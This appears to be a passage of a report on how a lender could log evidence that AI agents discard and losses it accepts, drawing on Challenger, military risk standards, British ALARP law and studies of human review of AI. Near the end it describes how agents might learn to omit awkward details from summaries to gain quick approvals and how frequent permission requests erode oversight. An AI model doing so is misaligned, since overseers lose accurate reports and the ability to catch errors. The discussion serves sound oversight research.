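NASA had a system for tracking unsolved problems. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed while still working on a repair. The employee who wrote the request told the Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff entered the problem as closed five days before the launch, so the system did not flag it at the readiness review. Mulloy later called the entry an error. A record of rejected evidence therefore has to include not only a status but also the reason for closing the matter and what would reopen it.

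### Methods that keep the other side

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from only collecting support for what they already believed. The analyst draws a table with rival explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. For the tax notice, the explanations would be "belongs to the bakery" and "belongs to another firm".

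The method then adds up only the ratings that count against each explanation. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows that this can produce strange results. Suppose explanation A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and explanation B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks higher because it scores −1 and A scores −2, even though four items strongly support A and only one weakly supports B.

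Fifty British intelligence analysts took part in a randomised test. Half learned the method and used it to work out which of four invented tribes a man belonged to, given twelve items of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. The other half worked as they liked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, report the results:

| | Used the method | Worked as they liked |
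|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Mandel and colleagues examined the same analysts' probability estimates. Those who used the method were better at judging which evidence was useful, but slightly less accurate overall. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability. The method did not make their judgements more consistent.

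So the lender has little reason to expect better decisions from it. But a record doesn't have to improve decisions, and the table may help people list everything they had. The difference of 23 against 17 could be luck, though, because the study was small and made many comparisons. The lender could use the table and skip the scoring. It should also keep items that fit every explanation equally well, despite Heuer's advice to remove them, because a later reader may disagree about which items those are.

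Engineers who argue that a system is safe are also tempted to collect support. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, took the opposite approach, which grew into a method called eliminative argumentation. People list the reasons to doubt a claim, and confidence in it rises as they eliminate them. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence simply as "absence of doubt". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives short definitions of the method's three kinds of doubt. Here they are for the claim that the bakery has no serious tax debt:

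- A rebutting doubt is a reason the claim might be false. A firm with a similar name owes $18,400.
- An undermining doubt is a reason the evidence might be unreliable. The tax database may be months out of date.
- An undercutting doubt is a flaw in the reasoning. A name score below 0.92 does not prove that two firms are different.

The agent dealt with the $18,400 by applying the matching rule. The important doubt was whether a name score could settle the question, and nobody raised it. The method doesn't protect against doubts that nobody lists.

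In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe Assurance 2.0, a related method for arguing that a critical system is safe. Anyone can attach a doubt, or "defeater", to any part of the argument. Before the argument is finished, its owners must refute each doubt or accept it as a residual risk. They can keep refuted doubts on file, hidden until needed, so that a later evaluator with the same worry can find the answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the rule strictly to advanced AI, holding that the argument does not support its main claim while any doubt is neither dismissed nor accepted.

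In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up sixteen criteria for documenting a doubt, including the expertise of whoever raised it, the reason for dismissing it, the risk that remains and the events that should prompt another look. The researchers tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet tested them with users, so nobody knows whether busy people would fill them in. The lender couldn't fill them in for 400 loans a day, but it could do so for the matching rule, because one careful argument would cover every file the rule applies to.

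### Dissent, overrides and exceptions

These methods depend on somebody writing the doubt down. NASA's rules now include a formal dissent procedure for people who disagree with a decision strongly enough to want a higher-level review. If time allows, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. This document goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that, and the outcome becomes part of the project's record. On the night before the Challenger launch, such a document would have gone to the shuttle program manager, who was not told of the objection.

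Under the NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions, an employee can challenge an established agency position in writing. A panel reviews the challenge, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. The lender could adopt a smaller version for credit officers who think a rule is wrong. It would need to protect their jobs, or few would use it.

Lenders already keep some records of disagreement. An override log lists the cases in which a person departed from the system's recommendation, usually with a name and a reason. An exception log lists loans outside policy, such as a mortgage too large for the property's value. In their guidelines on real estate lending, US regulators tell banks to report to their boards, at least quarterly, the total of loans above certain loan-to-value limits. The Legal 500 lists override tracking among the basic questions a bank should be able to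 answer about an AI tool.

An override log lets the lender check whether its officers were right to overrule the agent. It can compare defaults on loans that officers approved against the agent's advice with defaults on other loans. It can't check refusals this way, because those loans were never made.

The bakery's loan would appear in neither log, because the agent recommended approval, the officer agreed, and the file seemed to comply with policy. If the officer had disagreed, the lender would have a record of that, but it has none of the evidence that might have led her to disagree.

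### Four ways to lose evidence

Evidence can be missing from the officer's summary for four reasons, and software can log some of them much better than others. Apart from the tax notice, the examples in this table are hypothetical.

| What happened | Example | What software can log | Who must judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | No agent searched the county's court judgments | The searches that agents made, including failed ones | The workflow's owner |
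| Retrieved but dropped | The bakery's tax notice | The item, the rule and the score | The rule's owner |
| Weighed and discounted | A supplier complained of late payment, and the agent blamed a one-off dispute | The text the model received and the reason it generated | The credit officer |
| Raised by a person but overruled | An officer objected to a loan, and her manager approved it | The objection and the reply, if people write them down | Somebody senior to the manager |

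Software cannot log a document that no agent looked for, but it can compare the agents' searches with a list of required searches, which the workflow's owner has to write. It should also distinguish "no records found" from "the database did not respond", because both can leave the same blank in a summary. Each month, a person could repeat the searches for a few files by hand and look for sources missing from the list.

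Dropped evidence is the easiest kind to log, but sometimes it is dropped without anyone deciding to drop it. A search tool may return only the ten best matches out of thirty. If a file is longer than the model can read at once, the software may cut the oldest part. The lender's log should therefore include the number of results beyond the cut-off and any text the software removed. Logging the plans an agent rejected, as the Singapore meeting recommended, would not record these omissions, because a document may be dropped before the agent makes a plan.

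When an agent considers an item and gives it little weight, the log can be used to prove only that the model received the item. An investigator would need a counterfactual test to check the agent's stated reason. Whether the agent was right to discount the item is a credit judgement, which the officer can make only if the summary includes the item and the agent's reason for discounting it.

Two people should write the record of an overruled objection. The person who objected should write the objection itself, because the person who overruled it will tend to describe it as milder than it was. Marshall's director, for example, heard the objection described as a "concern".

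### The entry for the tax notice

Suppose the lender had checked 200 old notices with name scores from 0.85 to 0.92, and found that 170 belonged to other firms and 30 belonged to the applicants. Its software could then have written this entry on 12 March:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Notice of $18,400 in unpaid tax |
| Source | State tax database (log entry 3422) |
| Ground for rejection | Belongs to another firm: the name score is 0.88, and version 7 of the matching rule requires 0.92 |
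| Confidence | 85%, from 170 of 200 past notices in this range; no check of address or tax number |
| Rejected by | Document-sorting agent 4.0 (log entry 3466), under a rule that the head of credit modelling answers for; no person saw the notice |
| Reopen if | The address or tax number matches the application, the lender changes the matching rule, or the bakery misses a payment |

Putting 0.88 in the confidence field would be wrong, because that score measures how alike the names are. A higher score weakens the agent's ground for rejecting the notice. The 85% comes from what happened with similar notices. It leaves a 15% chance that an applicant for a $50,000 loan owes $18,400 in tax, which is high enough that most officers would make a phone call.

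The software should fill in the entry from the log and the test results, not from the model's stated confidence. It also has to watch for the events in the last row. When somebody changes the matching rule, it should list every entry that relied on the old version, and when the bakery misses a payment, it should send the notice to a person. If the software doesn't watch for these events, the entry is effectively closed even though the last row lists them.

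### Volume, privacy and lawsuits

If the agents set aside two of the six records they fetch for each application, they will reject 800 records a day. A person who spent a minute on each would need more than thirteen hours to read them all. Sending people too many records can also lead them to overlook the important ones. The Legal 500 warns that when AI monitoring tools produce many false alarms and the queue grows, managers may start to ignore serious warnings.

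Privacy law raises a harder problem, because the lender's reason for rejecting a notice can also be a reason to delete it. European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. If the agent is right that a notice belongs to somebody else, the lender is holding a record of tax debt owed by someone who never applied for a loan. The law mostly protects people rather than companies, but many small businesses are one person trading under a name, so it can cover notices about them too.

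The lender could partly solve this by keeping less. The entry needs the notice's reference number, the fields the agent compared and the result, but not the stranger's whole tax record. The lender could keep a full copy with restricted access until the time for complaints has passed, then delete it and keep the entry, though nobody could reread the notice after that.

The lender's lawyers may also object to the entry because it would be a dated record of what the lender knew. The Legal 500 makes this point about AI risk alerts, and it applies equally to rejected evidence. An alert and the lender's response to it may become evidence in a bankruptcy or in a dispute between banks that share a loan. They could help prove that the lender had notice of a problem, that its controls failed or that it broke its own policy.

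But the audit trail already shows that the lender had the notice, and without the entry there would be no recorded reason for ignoring it. The lender can't safely delete the trail, because courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. An entry that gives a sensible reason and a measured error rate would often help the lender's defence.

Recording rejected evidence won't always help. A lender that recorded a 15% chance of a serious tax debt and did nothing about it would look worse in court than one that never estimated the chance. The easiest remedy is to check for the debt by phone.

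According to The Legal 500, an alert does not automatically count as legal knowledge. Its effect depends partly on whether it reached someone with authority to decide. This creates a perverse incentive, because a lender could reduce its legal exposure by keeping bad news away from such people. The lender's board should treat a notice that no person saw as a fault in the workflow, even where a lawyer could use that as a defence.

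### A rule for choosing

The lender could log every rejected item in one line and write a full entry only for an item that could have changed the decision if it had counted. For an approval, that usually means bad news about the applicant. For a refusal it means good news, such as a repaid debt that the agent credited to somebody else. An officer should see the entry before she decides if either of these is also true:

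- The lender's tests put confidence in the rejection below 95%, or it has no tests.
- Somebody has changed the relevant rule or model in the past month.

All objections from people should get a full entry, since there will be few of them and they are hard to reconstruct later.

The bakery's notice would have qualified easily. The debt exceeded the $10,000 threshold at which a lender might require a second officer, confidence was 85%, and the matching rule was two weeks old. If fifteen of the 800 rejected records qualified each day and each took three minutes, the six officers would each spend seven and a half minutes a day on them, about the time they now have for one application.

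The rule depends on software to identify which items could matter, and the software will sometimes be wrong. So a person should also read a random sample of everything the agents rejected. If 1% of those rejections were serious mistakes, reading ten a day would give the lender an 88% chance of finding at least one within 21 working days.

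## Recording the losses that were accepted

A person who reads ten of the agents' 800 daily rejections will miss nearly all of the serious mistakes. Extra checking would find more, but at some point somebody at the lender decides that another hour of it costs more than it saves. From then on, the lender is choosing to accept the losses from mistakes it doesn't find. The US military has worked out in some detail who should sign for a choice like that.

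### Who can sign for a risk

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, covers defence equipment from design to disposal. AcqNotes, a guide to defence purchasing, lists a September 2023 amendment and includes AI and autonomy among the hazard sources engineers must assess. Engineers assign each hazard one of four severity categories and one of five probability levels, then read the risk level from a table. The severity categories also cover lesser injuries and environmental damage, which this version leaves out.

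| | Catastrophic: a death, or $10 million or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, or $1 million to $10 million | Marginal: lost work days, or $100,000 to $1 million | Negligible: less than $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
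| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist. Engineers can't assign it based on training or warnings, so by this standard a memo telling credit officers to watch for missing tax notices would not eliminate the hazard.

*MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) explains who can accept each level of risk under the department's purchasing policy. The program manager, who runs one project, can accept Low and Medium risks. A Serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who usually oversees several projects. A High risk goes to the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole service such as the Army.

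The official has to accept the risk before the hazard can reach people, equipment or the environment. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people exposed to the hazard, equivalent in rank to the official, must also formally agree. An acceptance holds only for the equipment as configured at the time and for the conditions in which it operates. If the risk later turns out to be higher, somebody has to accept it again.

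When engineers discover a hazard in equipment already in service, the alternative to accepting the risk is grounding the fleet. Gill notes that the forces using the fleet generally find grounding it unacceptable. She recommends accepting the risk for a set period, during which the program finds the money for a fix and installs it.

The lender's risk level depends on what counts as one event. If the lender recovered a little over half of the bakery's loan, it would lose about $22,500. That loss is Negligible on the military scale, but such losses happen often, so the risk is Medium and the lowest-ranking official can sign. However, one edit to the matching rule affects every application. If the losses come to $360,000 a year, they are Marginal, the risk is Serious, and an official one rank higher must sign. The standard's ratings apply to individual accidents, so a strict reader would use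 the lower figure. The lender should use the annual total, because otherwise a junior manager could accept large losses overall by approving them $22,500 at a time.

### When a precaution is too expensive

A signature from the right person doesn't show that the loss was worth accepting. British law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety specialists call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes the test in its guidance *ALARP "at a glance"* from *Edwards v National Coal Board*. In that 1949 case, the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The judges weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner could leave out the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion"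 between the two.

This reverses the usual presumption. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a precaution if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the precaution even if the costs are somewhat higher than the benefits, and it must justify leaving it out. *Edwards* is a slightly awkward basis for a modern regulator because it was a personal injury claim and predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces, as the safety magazine SHP points out.

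HSE has no formula for "gross". According to HSE, its nuclear specialists start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they use a factor of 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE multiplies the chance by the years, the number of casualties and a cash value for each casualty (£1,336,800 for a death, in 2003 prices). The total benefit of removing the risk is £9,283. HSE considers it unlikely that the company would have to spend more than 10 times that amount, so it might have to spend up to about £93,000.

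HSE does not consider a company's ability to pay when applying the test. If several precautions pass, the company should choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. These rules cover health and safety, not credit, so the lender would be adopting the reasoning voluntarily. The reasoning is still a useful addition to the American procedure, under which engineers must also reduce risk first, but only within the limits of "cost, schedule, and performance".

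### What the matching rule costs, and whom

Lenders estimate ordinary losses with a short formula:

`EL = PD × LGD × EAD`

EL is the expected loss. PD is the probability that the borrower defaults, LGD (loss given default) is the share of the debt the lender then fails to recover, and EAD (exposure at default) is the amount owed at default. The Basel rules, the international standards for banks, use the same three quantities. Aptivaa's *IRB Asset Classification*, a consultancy's copy of the relevant passage, multiplies PD by LGD and then by the exposure.

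Suppose the invented lender assumes a 4% chance of default on a $50,000 loan and expects to lose 45% of the money if it happens:

`4% × 45% × $50,000 = $900`

The $900 is an average loss per loan. Out of a hundred loans, 96 lose nothing and four lose $22,500 each. The lender can charge enough interest to cover that average. The Basel rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), set capital requirements for *unexpected* losses and deal with expected ones separately.

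The matching rule adds to the expected loss by hiding bad news. Of the 400 businesses that apply each day, suppose 32 have a tax notice, and the rule fails to connect 2% of those notices to the right applicant. That is 0.64 a day, or 160 in a year of 250 working days. Suppose also that the lender approves all 160 and that their real chance of default is 14%, ten points higher than it assumed:

`10% × 45% × $50,000 = $2,250 for each loan`

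`160 × $2,250 = $360,000 a year`

This means about sixteen extra defaults, which would be hard to spot. If the lender approves half its applicants, it makes 50,000 loans a year with a total expected loss of $45 million, and the matching rule adds less than 1% to that.

The estimate could be too high, because the lender would refuse some of the 160 for other reasons. It could also be too low, because a tax authority can sometimes collect its debt before other creditors, so the lender might recover less than usual. If the lender lost 60% on these loans, the extra expected loss would be $3,300 each, or $528,000 a year. HSE asks companies to test their figures in this way, especially when they use them to argue against a precaution.

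The rule also makes the opposite mistake of linking applicants to a stranger's notice. If it does this to 1% of the other 368 applicants, 920 businesses a year will wrongly appear to owe tax. Some will be refused a loan, and others may spend weeks proving that the debt isn't theirs.

The lender loses money when notices are missed, and false links harm innocent applicants. Borrowers who default also suffer, and the lender may pass its losses on through higher interest rates. But the lender's accounts will include the sixteen extra defaults and not the applicants it wrongly turned away. If the lender adjusts the rule only to reduce its recorded losses, it will keep shifting harm onto those applicants.

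The threshold decides how much of each error the lender gets. Suppose 600 notices a year have scores between the old threshold of 0.85 and the new one of 0.92. In the lender's test of 200 old notices in this range, 15% belonged to the applicant. At that rate, 90 of the 600 would belong to applicants and 510 to strangers. If each notice affects a different applicant, the lender has these choices:

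| Choice | Notices missed a year | Extra expected loss | Innocent applicants linked to a stranger's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.92 | 160 | $360,000 | 920 |
| Threshold of 0.85 | 70 | $157,500 | 1,430 |
| Threshold of 0.92, with a person checking scores from 0.85 to 0.92 | 70 | $157,500 | 920 |

Checking 600 notices for 15 minutes each takes 150 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $9,000 and saves $202,500, assuming the checkers make no mistakes. The lender doesn't need a special test to see that this is worth doing.

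The 920 false links are a harder case because the harm falls on other people. At a threshold of 0.92, the rule links 8,760 notices a year to applicants, including both right and wrong links. A person could check every link before it counted against anybody, which would take 2,190 hours and cost $131,400. If the lender valued each prevented false link at $100, the benefit would be $92,000, so the check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But the cost is 1.4 times the benefit, which is below the lowest factor that HSE's nuclear specialists use, so a lender following the British test would carry out the check.

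It seems fair to use both tests. The lender can accept losses of its own money on an ordinary calculation, and it should apply the stricter test to harm it causes applicants.

### The acceptance entry

Suppose the lender decides to have a person check the near-matches, but its engineers need three months to add the step. The lender wants the new threshold in the meantime because of complaints about strangers' debts. Before the edit took effect on 26 February, somebody could have written this:

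| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss accepted | About 40 missed tax notices and $90,000 in extra expected loss over three months |
| Who bears it | The lender |
| Assumptions | The lender approves every affected applicant; 14% default instead of 4%; it loses 45% of $50,000 on each default |
| Harm not accepted | About 230 false links to strangers' notices; until the expiry date, a person checks every link before it counts against an applicant |
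| Alternatives refused | Keep 0.85 until the new step is ready, which would create about 130 more false links; hold all near-match applications, which would delay about 150 businesses |
| Signatory | The chief risk officer, by name, on 25 February |
| Expiry | 31 May |
| Reopen if | In any month, at least 7 out of 20 near-matches checked by hand belong to the applicant (3 expected) |

The amount matters because an entry that accepted "some missed notices" would cover four thousand as well as four. With the actual entry on record, an investigator could ask whether the chief risk officer was right to accept losses like the bakery's.

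The last row has to contain something the lender can observe soon enough to act on. The default rate would be a poor choice because many of these loans will take a year or more to go bad. The lender can check twenty near-matches in five hours. If 15% do belong to applicants, chance alone would trigger a review in about 2% of months. Keeping false alarms this rare makes the check less sensitive. If the true share doubled to 30%, a single month's sample would trigger a review only about 39% of the time. A larger sample would detect that change more often.

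On 31 May, the threshold should return to 0.85 unless the new step is running or the chief risk officer signs again.

### Losses that nobody can accept for someone else

The chief risk officer can accept a $90,000 loss because the board has given her authority over the lender's money, but nobody has given her authority over the applicants' interests. In the military procedure, a representative of the people exposed to a serious risk must agree to it. The lender has no obvious equivalent. It could also ask the head of customer complaints to sign, if she has the same rank as the chief risk officer, but she would still be the lender's employee.

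Some harms are beyond anyone's authority to accept, most clearly unlawful discrimination. Suppose the lender finds that an agent marks down applications from businesses owned by women. A manager can't make that lawful by estimating the harm and signing for it, and her signature would only prove that she knew about it. HSE likewise says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot excuse a breach of a legal safety duty or justify an intolerable risk.

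This can happen with the matching rule even though nobody intended it. Surnames are less varied in some ethnic groups than in others, and many small businesses trade under their owner's name, so false links could fall more heavily on certain groups. The total of 920 wouldn't show this. Before anyone signs, the lender needs to know who the 920 are likely to be. The lender has to fix the rule if the difference is unlawful, and even if it is lawful, still owes those applicants the stricter test. European lenders have another reason to write down their reasoning, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

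### Thresholds that nobody chose

The lender had no acceptance entry when its agent raised the threshold, and other thresholds are adopted with even less thought. A supplier may sell a matching tool with the threshold already set to 0.90, and that setting determines who bears which errors even if nobody at the lender ever opens the settings page.

MIL-STD-882E sensibly makes a risk harder to approve when nobody has examined it. Some software acts without any chance for a person to intervene, and its failure could kill someone or cost at least $1 million. If engineers skip the required analysis of such software, they must record its contribution to the risk as High. The program manager must then document whether to pay for the analysis or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

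The lender could adopt this by searching its software for every number that determines what a credit officer sees. It would then send the chief risk officer any number that doesn't have both a test result and a signature, and there would probably be more of these than she expects.

A signed threshold can also become dangerous over time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had assumed that they knowingly broke them to keep to their schedule. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981, they analysed it and judged it tolerable, and the flights continued. In what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, each safe return made the next case of damage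 look more normal, and people came to accept more of it.

In 1985, NASA made the space shuttle's booster seals a formal constraint on launches, and Lawrence Mulloy waived it for one flight after another. He had the authority to do so, and the waivers are on record, but the paperwork didn't prevent the Challenger disaster.

The lender could drift in much the same way. Suppose it renews its acceptance of missed notices every three months, and each time the rate is half a percentage point higher, which looks like a small change. After six renewals, the rule misses 5% of notices instead of 2%, which is 400 a year, with an extra expected loss of $900,000, though nobody decided to accept that much. The early results would also have been reassuring, since few of the loans would have had time to default.

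To prevent this, each renewal should show the first figure anyone accepted as well as the latest one. The military standard keeps the first assessment of a hazard as a fixed baseline for this kind of comparison. The lender could also require the board's approval once the rate reaches 3%, however gradually it rose.

### Whether a price becomes permission

Some people will object that once a company puts a price on harm, it will feel free to cause it. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of Israeli day-care centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, provides some evidence for this. After the centres started fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could buy. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fines. A lending manager with a budget for 920 false links might likewise feel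 free to use it, and the applicants, unlike the day-care centres, wouldn't receive the money.

A reader of HSE's chemical plant example could also conclude that a small chance of killing 20 people is worth £93,000 and no more. HSE guards against this by treating the calculation as only one part of the argument. A company can't use the calculation to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

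The lender puts a price on harm whether or not it writes one down. By raising the threshold, the agent gave up $202,500 a year to spare 510 applicants from a false link, or about $397 for each applicant. The lender may think that is too much or too little, but nobody can object to the figure until somebody calculates it. If the lender believed that sparing an applicant was worth $397, it would also have to pay for a person to check all 8,760 links, since that costs only about $143 for each false link prevented.

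The objection is stronger against entries that contain only dollar figures. An entry that mentions a "$92,000 customer impact" makes it easy to forget that 920 businesses are involved. The lender should record harm to others as the number of people affected, with a description of what happens to them, and use dollar figures only for its own losses and the cost of precautions. The chief risk officer can then decide whether to spend $143 to stop an innocent business from being treated as a tax debtor. If she decides not to, the entry should give her reason.

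## Human review and the limits of approval

Several of the lender's precautions end with a person checking something, such as a near-match or a sample of rejected records. The cost estimates assumed this person makes no mistakes, but people who check an AI system's work often miss its errors, and a signature doesn't show how carefully they looked.

### Four forms of review

"Human in the loop" commonly describes automated processes in which a person takes part. That person's job varies widely, and what a reviewer can truthfully attest to by signing depends on the job.

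| Form of review | At the lender | What the reviewer can truthfully sign |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | An officer reads each file before the loan goes ahead | "I read the summary and the documents listed here, and approved the loan on that basis." |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | An officer watches running totals and can stop the agents | "I was on duty from 9 to 1, I could have stopped the agents, and nothing in these totals gave me a reason to." |
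| Sampling after the event | An officer reads randomly chosen files after the lender has paid out | "I read these 20 files and found one error." |
| Review of exceptions only | Software sends officers the files that meet set conditions | "I decided these 40 files. I did not see the other 360." |

All four kinds of review could have missed the problem with the bakery's loan. The officer who approved it read a summary that left out the tax notice. An officer watching totals would have had little to notice, because the February edit cut the number of notices linked to applicants from about 37 a day to about 35, and that number varies by about six by chance. A random sample of 20 of that day's 400 files had a 5% chance of including the bakery's, and the money would already have been paid out. A list of exceptions would have included the file only if somebody had chosen to list near-matches.

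The lender's form has one word, "Approved", which a reader could take to mean that the officer vouches for the whole file. The software could instead fill in which documents she opened and for how long. Signing would take her no longer, and nobody could later claim she had checked more than she did.

### 6.3 minutes a file

The six officers have 7.2 minutes a file only if they never take a break. With seven working hours a day each, they have less:

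`6 × 7 × 60 = 2,520 minutes a day`

`2,520 / 400 = 6.3 minutes a file`

If the lender took "approval before each action" literally and required a signature for each of the agents' 4,400 daily steps, an officer would have 34 seconds for each. If a proper review of a file takes 20 minutes, the six officers can review 126 files a day, and the lender would need 20 to review them all.

At one software company, AI increased the amount of work, but the number of reviewers didn't keep up. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to software, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

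| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company's output of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, and most of the extra load was approved without comment. Comparing changes by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that people were no less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes. The growing volume seems to explain the decline better than any special trust in AI.

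It's less clear that the thinner review did harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and follow-up repairs showed no sudden drop in quality. The researchers note that these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A lender would find it even harder to spot a decline, because bad loans take time to default.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 77.8% reported having more changes to review since AI-written changes became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI throughout the study period. For changes from accounts that the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

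### How people respond to an AI's advice

More time won't help much if reviewers tend to agree with whatever is on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequate checking. It leads to errors of commission, when a reviewer follows bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the system didn't flag. The officer who approved the bakery's loan arguably made both kinds of error.

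Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on pilots, doctors and military operators in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They explained both over-reliance and poor monitoring as problems of attention. People stop checking a system that is usually right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), summarising the review, notes that this happens especially when they have a lot else to think about. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

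Governments nevertheless kept requiring human oversight. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what most of these policies ask of them. He also concluded that the policies let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for flawed systems by blaming the person assigned to check them.

The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 45% among very experienced ones.

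The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got quite different results when it tested overseers in hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep money they had been lent. The researchers trained AI models to predict the results. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one "applicant" from each of 12 pairs of these participants, and were paid according to how one of their choices had performed.

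About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had. Most would have earned more by always following its advice, but even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one.

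Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. The overseers ignored much of the good advice, but the discriminatory AI still influenced the outcome. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. Participants had only a few euros at stake and nobody read a real loan file, so the percentages won't apply to the lender. Interviews with 13 of the participants may be more useful to it. The interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

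Newer trials use language models, which give reasons and cite sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. Each physician answered alone, saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

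In 48 cases the physician's original answer was right and the AI's was wrong. She kept her answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing sources at random, so the AI's errors that came with convincing sources may have been on harder questions. Still, a credit summary that cites a document for every statement looks much like the AI's answers in this trial, and the citations could make an officer less likely to object when the summary is wrong.

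The study's counts also imply that the AI alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians did better with it than without it but worse than if they had always agreed with it. This fits three randomised trials, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, none of which found that doctors working with an AI clearly outperformed the AI alone. If the same is true of credit officers, a lender can't assume that requiring a human signature improves the average decision. The requirement is justified only if the officers catch the errors that matter most, and the lender has to test whether they do.

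### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent asks for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. Because the agent usually works, they get little practice at the task and lose track of what it is doing, so they are poorly placed to notice when it makes a serious mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

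Mitchell and colleagues raise another danger, that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those make the next reviewer less careful. At the lender, an agent rewarded for quick approvals might learn to leave awkward details out of its summaries.

Decades of automation research support the earlier steps of this argument. The evidence about agents is newer and weaker. Much of it comes from software developers describing their own work, and the researchers present the training loop only as a possibility. He and colleagues found that reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes, but the cause could be overload rather than lost skill.

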